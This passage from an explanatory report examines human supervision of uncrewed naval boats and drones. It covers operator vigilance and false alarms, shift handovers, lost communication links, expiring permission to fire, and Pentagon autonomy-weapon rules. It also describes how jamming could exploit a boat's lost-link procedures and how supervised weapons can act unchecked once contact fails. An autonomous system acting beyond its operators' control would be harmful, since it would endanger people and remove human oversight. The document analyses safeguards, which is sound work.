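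Other errors spread because the machines share software or instructions. If all six patrol boats use the same faulty program, they may all label the same fishing boat as hostile. A mistaken order to a group can also affect every machine in it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes software from another OFFSET team that lets the commander order a tactic by drawing a gesture on a map. If the gesture could refer to more than one area, the software picks the nearest, so a slip of the hand could send several drones to the wrong place. During the final exercise, the team also changed its landing procedure, tested the change in simulation and used it on more than 70 aircraft the same day. The change worked, but a hidden fault in it could have affected all of them.

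Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that summaries such as heat maps can reduce workload, but people often need to see individual robots to find out what is wrong. They also tested how changes in a swarm's size affect the person watching it. In two online studies with 34 people in total, participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of one that disappeared.

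Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more at once tended to reduce it. When the number of drones fell slightly, participants often felt about as busy as before, or busier than if the number had not changed. An operator who takes over a colleague's boats may therefore need to receive them a few at a time, and she may not feel less busy right after losing one. But the task was far simpler than a real mission, and software could detect most missing drones without her.

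The display could show the worst-performing machine as well as the average, and how long ago each machine last reported. The operator could also inspect a few at random, which is better at catching shared faults than isolated ones. If 5 robots in 100 have a fault that the software hasn't detected, a random check of ten has about a 42% chance of including at least one of them. If all 100 share the fault, the operator can find it by inspecting any one closely.

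Group supervision helps least when each machine needs a separate decision from the commander. She may be able to direct a hundred robots while they search a town, but if each robot needs her approval before firing, the requests queue up like the patrol boats' proposals, and her fan-out for approving shots may be two or three robots.

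## Watching for hours and days: attention, false alarms and shift changes

The people ashore have too little to do for most of a ten-day patrol, although an officer can be overloaded when requests to fire queue up. If each of the six boats meets 20 vessels a day and one vessel in 1,000 is hostile, a hostile one turns up about every eight days. An operator who works one of three daily watches will meet one every 25 days on average. Better software also makes mistakes rarer. If it mislabels one contact in 100, the control room has about one mistake a day to catch, but if it mislabels one in 10,000, people have to stay alert for about 83 days to catch one.

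### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council. He published his first results in 1948.

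Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step every second. They had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every 100 movements. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

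In one experiment, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly. People who took a break recovered completely. Psychologists call the decline in accuracy the vigilance decrement, and later experiments suggest that at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. He told one group to expect more signals once an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. Another group had to listen for a telephone while they watched. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they improved sharply after a message an hour into the watch urged them to try harder. A commander may therefore do more to keep a crew alert by calling them in the middle of a watch than by warning them at the start that the night may be dangerous.

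Watchers miss many signals even before their performance declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce results from three laboratories in which people at first detected between 67% and 85% of signals. By the end, after 80 minutes or more, they detected between just over 50% and about 75%.

The decline has three main explanations. Watchers may become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, perhaps because they learn how rare real ones are. They may become worse at telling a signal from the background. Or their attention may wander, so that they see nothing for a few seconds. Klein and Feltmate think that several causes usually operate together, and they warn that some of the apparent loss of perception comes from the way researchers calculate it. The cause matters to a navy because a brighter symbol on the screen may help a watcher who can't make out the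 signal, but it does little for one who has seen it and dismissed it.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) describes a dispute over whether any of this applies to a control room. Hancock blames the decrement on the dull displays typical of laboratories, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Warm and colleagues think that even a good display leaves the operator watching instead of acting once automation has taken over the work, and their own drone experiment did produce a decrement. Older experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor, which is closer to watching six boats, found little or no decline over several hours, but the watchers still missed many signals.

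### Four hours with little to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) tested conditions closer to the real job. Thirty people, three at a time in a mock control room, each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The software planned the routes and prompted them to decide on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants chose areas to search, labelled the targets the vehicles found and approved attacks on hostile ones. They also had snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

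On average, participants were distracted 44% of the time, mostly by phones, email, books and homework. They gave the simulation their full attention 34% of the time, and for the remaining 22% they watched it while doing something else, such as eating. Full attention fell until the third hour and then levelled off. Yet people generally responded faster to the software's prompts as the session went on, perhaps because they were still learning the task.

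People who paid more attention tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but the link was weak. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The runner-up scored only 1% below the winner by looking away and returning at regular intervals. (Accounts of how long he was distracted range from almost a third of the session to about 45%.)

MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that the simulation needed human input 5% of the time, but participants spent 11% of the time interacting with it. The extra activity helped them find and destroy targets, but it also interfered with the software's tracking of targets.

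How well the runner-up's method works depends on how long a problem can wait. Suppose an operator looks at the screen for one minute in every ten and acts at once on what she sees. If problems can start at any moment, she will catch 70% of those that leave her six minutes to act, but only 11% of those that leave her seven seconds. In the experiment, operators lost points for responding late, and the targets did not return fire.

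### Twelve hours outside a house

Real drone crews work longer than four hours. A Predator shift could last up to 12 hours. MIT News quotes a former squadron commander who said a crew might watch one suspected hiding place for weeks or months.

Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, studied 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff in Nevada who worked on Predator missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. Their shifts lasted eight and a half hours and overlapped by half an hour. Before and after a shift, participants took tests of reaction time and mental arithmetic, and the pilots flew a simulator. Performance, mood and alertness declined during day, evening and night shifts. Nearly 55% of participants may have met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, in which working hours disrupt sleep. Crews reported moderate or greater boredom,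 and the more bored members responded more slowly.

This is evidence that the crews were tired, but the tests did not measure whether they missed targets. The volunteers also came from a unit that had worked at a wartime pace for more than three years, so a rested unit might do better. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier Army study in which drone operators working at night detected and recognised fewer targets, and reacted more slowly, when flights lasted eight to ten hours. Working at night made no difference on three-hour flights.

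A larger survey suggests that the Nevada unit was not unusual. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 46% of pilots of the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, described high operational stress. The main causes included long hours, frequent shift changes, too few staff and the "mind numbing" job of watching sensor pictures.

### Letting the machine call

Monitoring by exception lets an operator do other work instead of watching constantly. The software compares the boats' sensor data with conditions a planner has set and alerts her only when one is met, such as when a vessel looks hostile, an engine is overheating or a boat is close to the edge of its sector.

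The weakness is that when real threats are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the boats' detector catches 95% of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 1,000 vessels, the single hostile one produces 0.95 of an alarm on average, while the 999 harmless ones produce about 50:

**false alarms for each true alarm = (999 × 0.05) ÷ (1 × 0.95) ≈ 53**

When an alarm sounds, the chance that the vessel is hostile is less than 2%, even though the detector classifies 95% of vessels correctly.

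In ten days the boats meet 1,200 vessels and the detector flags about 61 of them, or six a day, which is manageable. But an operator who works one watch in three will receive about 20 alarms during the patrol, and most likely all of them will be false. By the eighth day she has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. How much this matters depends partly on how easily she can check an alarm. In the RoboLeader experiments, people coped well with false alarms that they could check with a glance at the map, but a blurred shape three miles away in the dark takes longer to check.

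Silence from the detector is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the strait is quiet, that the detector has missed a hostile vessel, or that it has stopped working. If the detector sent a message every few minutes confirming that it was running, the operator could notice a breakdown or a lost link, but not a missed vessel.

### What a higher threshold costs

A detector usually gives each vessel a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The navy can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more hostile vessels. The table assumes that the scores of harmless and hostile vessels follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width. Each row shows the same detector with a different threshold.

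| Hostile vessels caught | Harmless vessels flagged | False alarms in ten days | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17% | 201 | 169 |
| 95% | 5% | 60 | 53 |
| 83% | 1% | 12 | 12 |
| 58% | 0.1% | 1 | 2 |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, moving from the 95% row to the 83% row saves the crew eight hours per patrol. But the boats then miss one more hostile vessel about every seven patrols. That trade-off might be good if hostile vessels are smugglers and bad if they carry explosives.

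The calculation also leaves out how the operator reacts to false alarms. If 60 false alarms make her so sceptical that she dismisses one true alarm in five, the effective detection rate falls from 95% to 76%. The higher threshold, at 83%, would then catch more hostile vessels as long as she takes nearly all of its few alarms seriously. The detector's scores alone are not enough to find the best threshold, so the navy would have to test it with tired crews in the middle of a long patrol.

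### Twenty-nine new crews

If the control room works three watches a day, the ten-day patrol has 30 watches and 29 shift changes. At each change, the people who understand what the boats are doing go home while the boats carry on. The new crew has to learn at least four kinds of things.

| What the new crew must learn | Example | If nobody passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| **Orders** | Since yesterday, the boats may not hail vessels in the ferry lane | The crew orders a hail that the commander has banned |
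| **Faults** | Boat 3's camera mists up after midnight | The crew trusts a label based on a bad picture |
| **Unresolved contacts** | A trawler has crossed sector 2 twice without transmitting an identity | The third crossing looks like the first |
| **Earlier overrides** | An operator told boat 5 to ignore a vessel she had recognised | The boat goes on ignoring it, and nobody knows why |

The screen shows most of what is happening now but little of what happened earlier. The new crew can see that boat 5 is not following a nearby vessel, and may assume that the software classified the vessel as harmless.

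Small losses at each shift change add up. If each crew passes on 95% of what it knows, entirely by word of mouth, a fact from the first watch has an 86% chance of being passed on through three changes, but only a 23% chance of being passed on through all 29. Facts can also change as crews repeat them. "Probably a fishing boat" at midnight may have become "a fishing boat" by breakfast, although nobody has looked at it again.

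Studies of air traffic controllers show that the first minutes after a controller takes over are risky even when the briefing is good. Thompson and colleagues cite a 1959 experiment in which controllers performed markedly worse for the first five minutes. In a later study of real errors, mistakes were most frequent in the first 15 minutes. Nearly half happened within 30 minutes, but chance alone would produce about that share if a controller's turn lasts about an hour. Several military drones have also crashed during crew changes or as an indirect result of them.

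An accident on 31 August 2025 shows how a rare event can coincide with a change of crew. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a Reaper returning to base after nearly 19 hours in the air. In South Dakota, the outgoing supervisor, who was also a pilot, was briefing the next shift's supervisor when the pilot at the controls asked for a toilet break. The outgoing supervisor went to take over and got a short briefing, and the engine failed before the other pilot came back. The crew did not know that mechanics had replaced the engine three days earlier and that this was its first flight.

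The investigators attributed the failure to a chafed wire that cut off the fuel. The crew followed their checklists and tried an extra restart, so a fuller briefing would probably not have saved the aircraft. But if a pilot could have fixed the problem, the person who had to find it would have been in the seat for only a few minutes and would have lacked the most useful clue.

### Shorter watches, chimes and a second pair of eyes

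Shorter watches have the best evidence. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a break, and the Army's operators kept up their performance at night when flights were short. But those operators preferred longer turns, which they felt gave them a better grasp of the situation. Shorter watches also mean more handovers, and the ten-day patrol would have 479 of them with half-hour watches. If each new operator is at her worst for the first five minutes, those minutes would make up a sixth of all watching time, compared with about 4% for two-hour watches. A navy could avoid much of this by having two people in the same room swap jobs every half-hour, because the one taking over the screens would already know about the trawler.

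Inserted tasks have had mixed results. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, half-minute interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detections. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried something similar with the simulation from the four-hour study, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes meant to draw their attention back to the screen.

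Overall, scores were slightly lower with the chimes, though not significantly. Some participants were confused because the chimes prompted them to pay attention when they already were. The most distracted student did better than average with the chimes and worse than average without them, but one person is very little evidence. The group was also unusually attentive, distracted only 12% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence about bored crews.

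Artificial contacts might work better than chimes, because they give the operator what she is meant to look for. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and that people trained with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rare. The navy could add two simulated hostile vessels to each watch and tell the operator afterwards whether she caught them. This feedback would probably help, since Mackworth found that it reduced or removed the decline. But she might come to assume that every hostile vessel is a test. The software would also have to remove the simulated vessels at once if a real one appeared, and must never let a boat act on them.

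The case for a second watcher, like the case for a second check on a target, depends largely on the two people's lapses being unrelated. At four in the morning their lapses may well be related, since both people are tired and looking at the same picture. They may also distract each other, as participants in the four-hour study did about 9% of the time. A second person is clearly useful for dealing with a problem, which is different from noticing it. During the Reaper emergency, other pilots came in to handle the radio and check the crew's work.

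An automated monitor doesn't get bored, and it can reduce false alarms if it combines different kinds of evidence. Suppose the boat checks every vessel its radar flags with a thermal camera, which also catches 95% of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the two sensors' mistakes are unrelated, the boat alerts the operator to about 90% of hostile vessels, with fewer than three false alarms for each true one. Raising the radar detector's threshold could not achieve this by itself. But a fishing boat that looks odd on radar may also look odd on camera, so the real figures would be worse. The operator also has even less to do, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that the old attention problems return when an automated system breaks down or meets something unusual.

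Recording reasons helps with shift changes, not boredom. If each operator writes down why she overrode the software, the thirtieth crew can read what the first crew wrote instead of depending on 29 retellings. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Accidents have followed poor handovers, and the Reaper's pilots did not know a fact that was in the maintenance records, but these cases do not show how many accidents a log would prevent. A log can also grow too long for anyone to read, so each entry needs a time by which somebody must check or delete it. "02:10: boat 5 to ignore contact 14, local fishing boat with broken transmitter, look again at sunrise" takes less than a minute to write, and the morning crew will know when to stop relying on it.

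## Loss of contact and orders that go out of date

Even an alert crew with a well-kept log cannot help a boat it has lost contact with. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a test, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Longer missions are likely to include more such breaks, during which the boats have only the orders they already carry.

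### Why a boat falls silent

Distance is the simplest cause of lost contact. Because the Earth is curved, a shore antenna 30 metres high can reach a boat with a three-metre mast only up to about 30 km away. Beyond that, the signal must go through an aircraft, another vessel or a satellite, and whoever runs the relay can cut it off. Marine Link cites a Reuters report that Elon Musk switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory.

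A working link may also carry too little data. In April 2025, during Navy tests with several boats and flying drones, Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control them all. In its safety report, the Navy also faulted radios and a network system from two other companies. If live video from one boat takes two megabits a second, video from 24 boats takes 48, while short text reports from all of them take almost nothing. A supervisor may therefore still receive the software's labels after losing the video she would use to check them.

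Under water the problem is worse, because seawater absorbs radio waves. Very low frequency signals can reach a submarine perhaps 20 metres down, but they carry only short messages, and the submarine cannot reply the same way because the transmitter is far too big to fit on board. Sound travels much further through water than radio, but it is slow and carries little data. At 1,000 bits a second, a 100-kilobyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to send.

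An enemy may jam the link, or the navy may choose radio silence to avoid detection, since two receivers in different places can locate a transmitter by crossing their bearings. The Orca, a large uncrewed submarine that Boeing builds for the US Navy, has a design range of about 6,500 nautical miles. A voyage of that length would take about 90 days at three knots. If the Orca raised an antenna for five minutes twice a day, it would be in contact for about 15 hours, or 0.7% of the voyage.

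The boats in the strait should do much better. If their links work 99% of the time and fail at random, about 12 of the 1,200 encounters in ten days will happen while a boat is out of contact. But failures are unlikely to be random if somebody is jamming the boats, because a smuggler would switch on a jammer just before crossing.

### Supervision that ends unnoticed

Suppose the link fails on the fourth night while the operator is supervising a boat's approach to the unknown vessel. The boat keeps turning, filming and hailing the vessel, but she can no longer stop it, so it is now human-instructed, whatever its official category. If the picture on her screen freezes instead of disappearing, she may not notice the failure for a while.

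*UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization*, a project prepared at George Mason University, describes the same change in remotely piloted aircraft. When the link fails, the aircraft "becomes autonomous until the link is re-established" and follows programmed procedures. The Department of the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021) treats an ocean glider monitored from an operations centre as human-supervised, and a surface vessel working alone in a "set operating box" as nearly independent. If a supervised boat's antenna breaks, the boat can immediately become nearly independent.

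A gun that needs the operator's permission stops firing when the link fails, but one that fires unless she stops it can keep firing. Designers can program the boat to lock the second kind of gun when contact fails, but the boat needs time to detect the failure. If the shore station sends a signal every ten seconds and the boat treats the link as lost only after six missed signals, the boat may act unsupervised for a full minute.

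The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to prevent the weapons from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if they lost contact. The 2023 version no longer states this requirement. The change may matter little for semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition engage only targets an operator has selected.

Losing contact matters more for supervised weapons. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out that the Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel to defend it without senior review. The old exemption from that review covered only weapons defending places or vehicles with people in them, who could physically switch off a malfunctioning weapon. On an uncrewed vessel, the communications link may be the only way to switch it off.

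Under the Department of Defense's definition, the operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene even if the system fails, and the department's directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. This suggests that a gun that keeps choosing targets after losing contact does not qualify as supervised, though the directive does not state this outright.

### What the boat does when nobody answers

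The mission order for the strait covers low fuel and lost position but not a lost link, so the boats would carry on if they lost contact. A planner who noticed the omission could choose among five common kinds of lost-link behaviour.

| Behaviour | Reasonably safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | The boat is in open water and the break is short | It is in a ferry lane, or an enemy is close enough to board it |
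| **Return** | The route home is clear | An enemy can follow it, or many boats enter one channel together |
| **Continue** | The order still fits and a mistake would do little harm | The order includes an attack, or somebody has since changed it |
| **Continue without weapons** | The boat's reports are useful and nobody depends on its gun | The gun is protecting people |
| **Shut down** | The control software is faulty, or people are in the water nearby | The boat could drift ashore; an aircraft would crash |

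The right choice depends on how long the loss of contact will last, which nothing on board can predict. If all six boats lose contact for an hour and wait, the navy loses six boat-hours of patrolling. If they turn for home at once, they spend an hour leaving and another coming back, so the navy loses 12 boat-hours. If they keep patrolling, it loses none. But if a jammer stays on for three days, boats that wait may use up the fuel they need to get home.

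Designers of uncrewed aircraft face the same choice. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, studied procedures already in use, including turning back one minute or eight minutes after losing the link, and continuing along the programmed route. At the 110 knots of their simulated aircraft, waiting the extra seven minutes means flying about 13 nautical miles further before turning back. A longer delay may give the link time to recover and avoid an unnecessary return, but until it recovers the aircraft keeps flying towards its destination and nobody can redirect it.

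They tested these procedures with 12 retired air traffic controllers, who managed a busy simulated sector near Los Angeles with one uncrewed aircraft in it. None of the procedures significantly affected how often aircraft came too close together, how quickly traffic moved or how hard the controllers felt they were working. This is mildly reassuring, but a modest effect could easily go undetected with only 12 participants, and the simulated aircraft always behaved as its programmers intended.

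Fern and colleagues cite two real cases in which the lost-link procedure, which a drone follows when it loses contact with its operator, did not go as the crew expected. In 2010 a Fire Scout, a Navy drone helicopter, flew into restricted airspace around Washington, and in 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 stealth drone in the Middle East. Fern and colleagues also note that procedures differed between aircraft and missions, so a controller could not assume that two drones would react to a lost link in the same way.

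A boat that stops and waits is also an obstacle to other boats. David Jeans of Reuters reported that during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Jeans does not mention a lost link, but the same thing could happen if one boat stopped after losing contact and nearby boats did not detect that it had stopped.

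For the patrol, a sequence would probably work better than any single behaviour. A boat that loses contact could lock its gun at once and continue watching and recording for an hour. If contact had not returned by then, it could move out of the ferry lane and wait, and after six hours it could go home. When contact returned, the boat would send a summary of what it had done. The gun would stay locked until a person released it, so that an operator who fixed an antenna would not also restore permission to fire by doing so.

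An enemy can learn the sequence too. If six hours of jamming reliably sends every boat home, a smuggler can clear the area by running a jammer for that long. The navy could give the boats different delays, so that some stay while others leave, but this makes them harder for their own side to predict.

### Six hours at 20 knots

Suppose an operator orders a boat to find a particular ship, gives its last known position and then loses contact. The ship could have gone in any direction, so the area in which it might be is a circle that grows with time:

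**search area = π × (speed × time since the last sighting)²**

For a ship that can make 20 knots:

| Time since last sighting | Furthest it could have gone | Search area in square nautical miles | Compared with one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 nautical miles | 1,300 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 60 nautical miles | 11,300 | 9 |
| 6 hours | 120 nautical miles | 45,000 | 36 |
| 24 hours | 480 nautical miles | 724,000 | 576 |

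A boat moving at 15 knots whose radar reaches ten miles on each side can search 300 square nautical miles an hour. It would need more than six days to cover the six-hour circle, and the ship would keep moving all that time.

The larger danger is finding the wrong ship. If there is one similar vessel in every 1,000 square nautical miles, the circle holds about one of them after an hour and about 45 after six. The same order now requires the weapon to pick one ship from among many, much like the order to the drones whose tanks had scattered. The 2012 rule on lost contact would not have prevented this mistake, because it allowed a weapon to attack a target that an operator had already selected, and the software could mistake another ship for that target.

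The circle is a worst case, because ships keep to lanes, avoid shallow water and usually have a destination. In a long strait 12 miles wide, a ship can only go one way or the other, so the area it could be in grows in proportion to time and is about six times as large after six hours as after one. A moored ship may not move at all. Orders therefore go out of date at different rates depending on the target, and a single time limit for every target will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

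### A ceasefire looks like any other morning

Better sensors would help with a ship that has moved, but some changes can't be detected by any sensor. Suppose an uncrewed submarine listens for messages at 06:00 and 18:00. At 07:00 two governments announce a ceasefire that starts at 10:00. The submarine won't receive the news until 18:00, so for the first eight hours of the ceasefire its orders still allow it to attack. Its sonar can identify an enemy warship perfectly, but can't detect that attacking the ship is no longer permitted.

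An order can go out of date because the rules of engagement change, friendly forces capture a harbour, or someone discovers a fault in the boats' software. If such changes come at random, on average once every five days, an order has a 5% chance of being out of date after six hours, 18% after a day and 86% after ten days. A planner who writes a careful order for the whole patrol should therefore expect something relevant to change before the boats return.

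A machine that receives news of a ceasefire must also check that the message is genuine. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, dismissing leaflets about the end of the Second World War as enemy tricks. He stopped only when his former commander came to relieve him in person. If a boat accepts any ceasefire message, an enemy can easily stop it with a fake one, but if its checks are too strict, it may keep fighting after a real ceasefire, as Onoda did. Brutzman and Blais propose digital signatures, which let software check who sent a message, and a tamper-resistant record that would reveal whether any message in a series had gone missing.

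Panter argues in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* that an opponent in a crisis may be unable to tell whether a vessel's owners can recall it. A government might even pretend that it cannot recall a vessel, to make a threat more convincing. If a boat attacks an hour into a ceasefire, the other side has to guess whether somebody ordered the attack, the boat was following an old order, or it malfunctioned. Its owners may not know either until they recover it.

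### Permission that runs out

The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) dealt with a version of this problem. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

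These rules fit quite well with how the search area grows. A mine drifting on a two-knot current may be two nautical miles away after an hour and 48 after a day. An anchored mine stays where its owners recorded it, and the convention requires governments only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time". This is a much weaker obligation, although an anchored mine can still remain dangerous after the war ends.

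A navy can build similar limits into its boats' orders, at some cost to the mission.

| Safeguard | Example on the patrol | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Expiry time** | Permission to follow a named ship ends after 30 minutes | The boat may give up just before it finds the ship |
| **Geographic limit** | The boat may not leave its sector | A smuggler is safe on the other side of the line |
| **Scheduled check-in** | The boat reports and collects new orders every six hours | Each transmission may reveal where it is |
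| **Authority that lapses** | The gun locks unless a person renews permission every 12 hours | Anyone who jams the link for long enough disarms the boat |
| **Log review** | Staff examine the boat's decisions after it returns | It takes time and cannot undo a mistake |

An order's expiry time should depend on how far the target can move. A ship that can make 20 knots can travel ten nautical miles in 30 minutes. If the planner will not rely on a sighting once the ship could be farther away than that, the order should expire 30 minutes after the sighting. A sighting of a moored ship could stay reliable for days, but the order would still need a time limit because a ceasefire might begin or the rules might change.

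The 2023 American directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a period and an area that match what commanders intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator. A boat that is out of contact cannot get that input, so it must stop if it cannot finish within those limits. Scharre notes that the limit on area is new, and infers that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space. The directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could still choose a period of a month and an area as large as an ocean.

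A submarine can check in without revealing itself by receiving new orders broadcast from shore and not transmitting a reply. But then the people ashore do not learn whether their message arrived, which matters especially after a ceasefire.

A permission that expires deals with this uncertainty, because officers on shore who have heard nothing and sent no renewal can still work out when the gun will lock. If the shore sends a renewal every four hours and each lasts 12, the boat loses its permission only after three in a row fail to arrive. If each renewal has a one-in-ten chance of being lost and the losses are unrelated, any given three will all fail one time in 1,000. Jamming makes the losses related because it can block several renewals in a row, so the boats may lose the use of their weapons just as an attack begins. The navy can accept this more easily for uncrewed boats than for a frigate.

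A person should send the renewal, because an automatic one sent every four hours shows only that the transmitter works. The boat must keep its authority to navigate when its authority to fire lapses, or it could drift in a ferry lane.

Of all the safeguards, reviewing logs takes the least work while the boats are at sea and the most afterwards. The six boats produce 1,440 hours of video in ten days, which would take one person 180 eight-hour days to watch. A useful log therefore needs an index of decisions, so that a reviewer can go directly to each hail, changed label and loss of contact. Panter adds that an aerial drone returns to base within hours of an attempted hack, whereas a ship or submarine may stay out far longer before anyone can examine its computers. If the vessel sent a short summary at every check-in, its crew ashore could notice some problems before the voyage was over.

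### A week at sea instead of six months

The safeguards would matter most on missions of several months, but keeping machines running that long has proved difficult. The Navy had meant some of its uncrewed surface vessels to run by themselves for months. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told a defence industry event in September 2022 that they were lasting "more like a week at a time" before they needed fuel and repairs, according to Seapower's *Analyst*. Some might need people on board permanently.

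The 2025 tests show how much human help the newer boats needed, though they did not measure endurance. Besides the collision and the Starlink outage, the Navy had an accident in which a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. The captain was rescued. A source told Jeans that this accident and the collision resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with one of those companies.

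These were tests, which are meant to find faults, and journalists are more likely to hear about a crash than about a week without problems. The tests still show that a boat can need people nearby for reasons unrelated to its orders.

Clark thinks most uncrewed vehicles are either so automated that they work apart from the rest of the force or so dependent on an operator that they can do little without one. He sees more value in the "messy middle", where a machine does much of the work alone and people step in as the mission requires. This would give commanders more options and help to make up for the software's weaknesses. For example, the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, can fly by itself, but Clark thinks it needs people to run its sensors and direct it if the Navy wants to use it to find targets for missiles. He estimates that 90% of the Pentagon's missions belong in the middle,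 though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Clark also argues, with Patt in *Ukraine Embraces the 'Messy Middle' to Win the Drone War*, that the middle copes better with jamming. They compare Russia's Orlan-10, which needed a constant, high-quality link, with Ukraine's early use of the Switchblade, which could search along a planned route and needed its operator only for the attack, giving jammers fewer chances to disrupt it.

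The argument holds for the search, but the Switchblade still needed its link for the attack, when it was close to the enemy and jamming was likely to be strongest. A machine in the middle can tolerate long losses of contact only if it does not need a person during them, and an enemy will try to cut the link when it does. Clark also admits that planners cannot easily build a force without knowing how much human help each mission will take.

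The war at sea offers some support for remote control. Ukraine's drone boats are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, yet according to Jeans they have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. The two are not fully comparable, because Ukraine's boats often make a single one-way trip across a fairly small sea, while the American boats are meant for a possible war with China across the Pacific, where a remote operator would depend entirely on satellites. Clark is willing to accept occasional Starlink outages in exchange for a cheap link that works almost everywhere.

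His case is strongest for vessels that need regular maintenance anyway. If a boat has to meet a support ship every week, the ability to operate for six months without contact is of little use. The mechanics could bring signed orders and collect the logs, which would give the navy about 25 chances in six months to correct an outdated instruction, even if every radio link had failed. But the navy would have to send a crewed ship into the same waters each time, and it bought uncrewed boats partly to keep crews out of those waters.

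## What military rules require of human judgement

The navy that owns the patrol boats largely decides when permission to fire expires and which shots a person must approve. Law and government policy restrict those decisions, though less tightly than officials sometimes suggest. The best-known policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

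### What "appropriate" leaves open

The main rule in the Department of Defense directive is that weapons with autonomous functions must allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require anyone to control it by hand.

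Suppose a planner studies the traffic in the strait, chooses an empty sector and a quiet hour, and releases the boats to fire on enemy attack craft. She has exercised judgement in this sense, even if she is asleep when they fire. The level of judgement may or may not have been appropriate. A US government paper from August 2018, which the primer quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

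Some flexibility is sensible, since a gun that shoots down mortar shells and a boat on a ten-day patrol need different kinds of oversight. But a rule this flexible is hard to break. Two officers could disagree about whether a ten-day permission to fire is appropriate, and under the directive they could settle the matter only by asking more senior people.

The directive's other rules are more concrete. The operator's display must clearly show which actions she has to perform and which the system will perform. It must also report the system's status and give her clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display could have helped the officer in the Hornet case of 2003. Testers must try the weapon against opponents who use realistic countermeasures. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level, although the directive adds that this does not mean avoiding all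 risk by never firing.

### Which boats need a senior review

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering carry out the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers then want evidence from tests, a full legal review, and proof that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly.

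Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews, though they still go through the ordinary approval process.

| Weapon | Senior review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No | A patrol boat's gun that fires only at targets an officer has selected |
| Supervised, defending a crewed ship or a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks by equipment | No | A frigate's gun that shoots down missiles |
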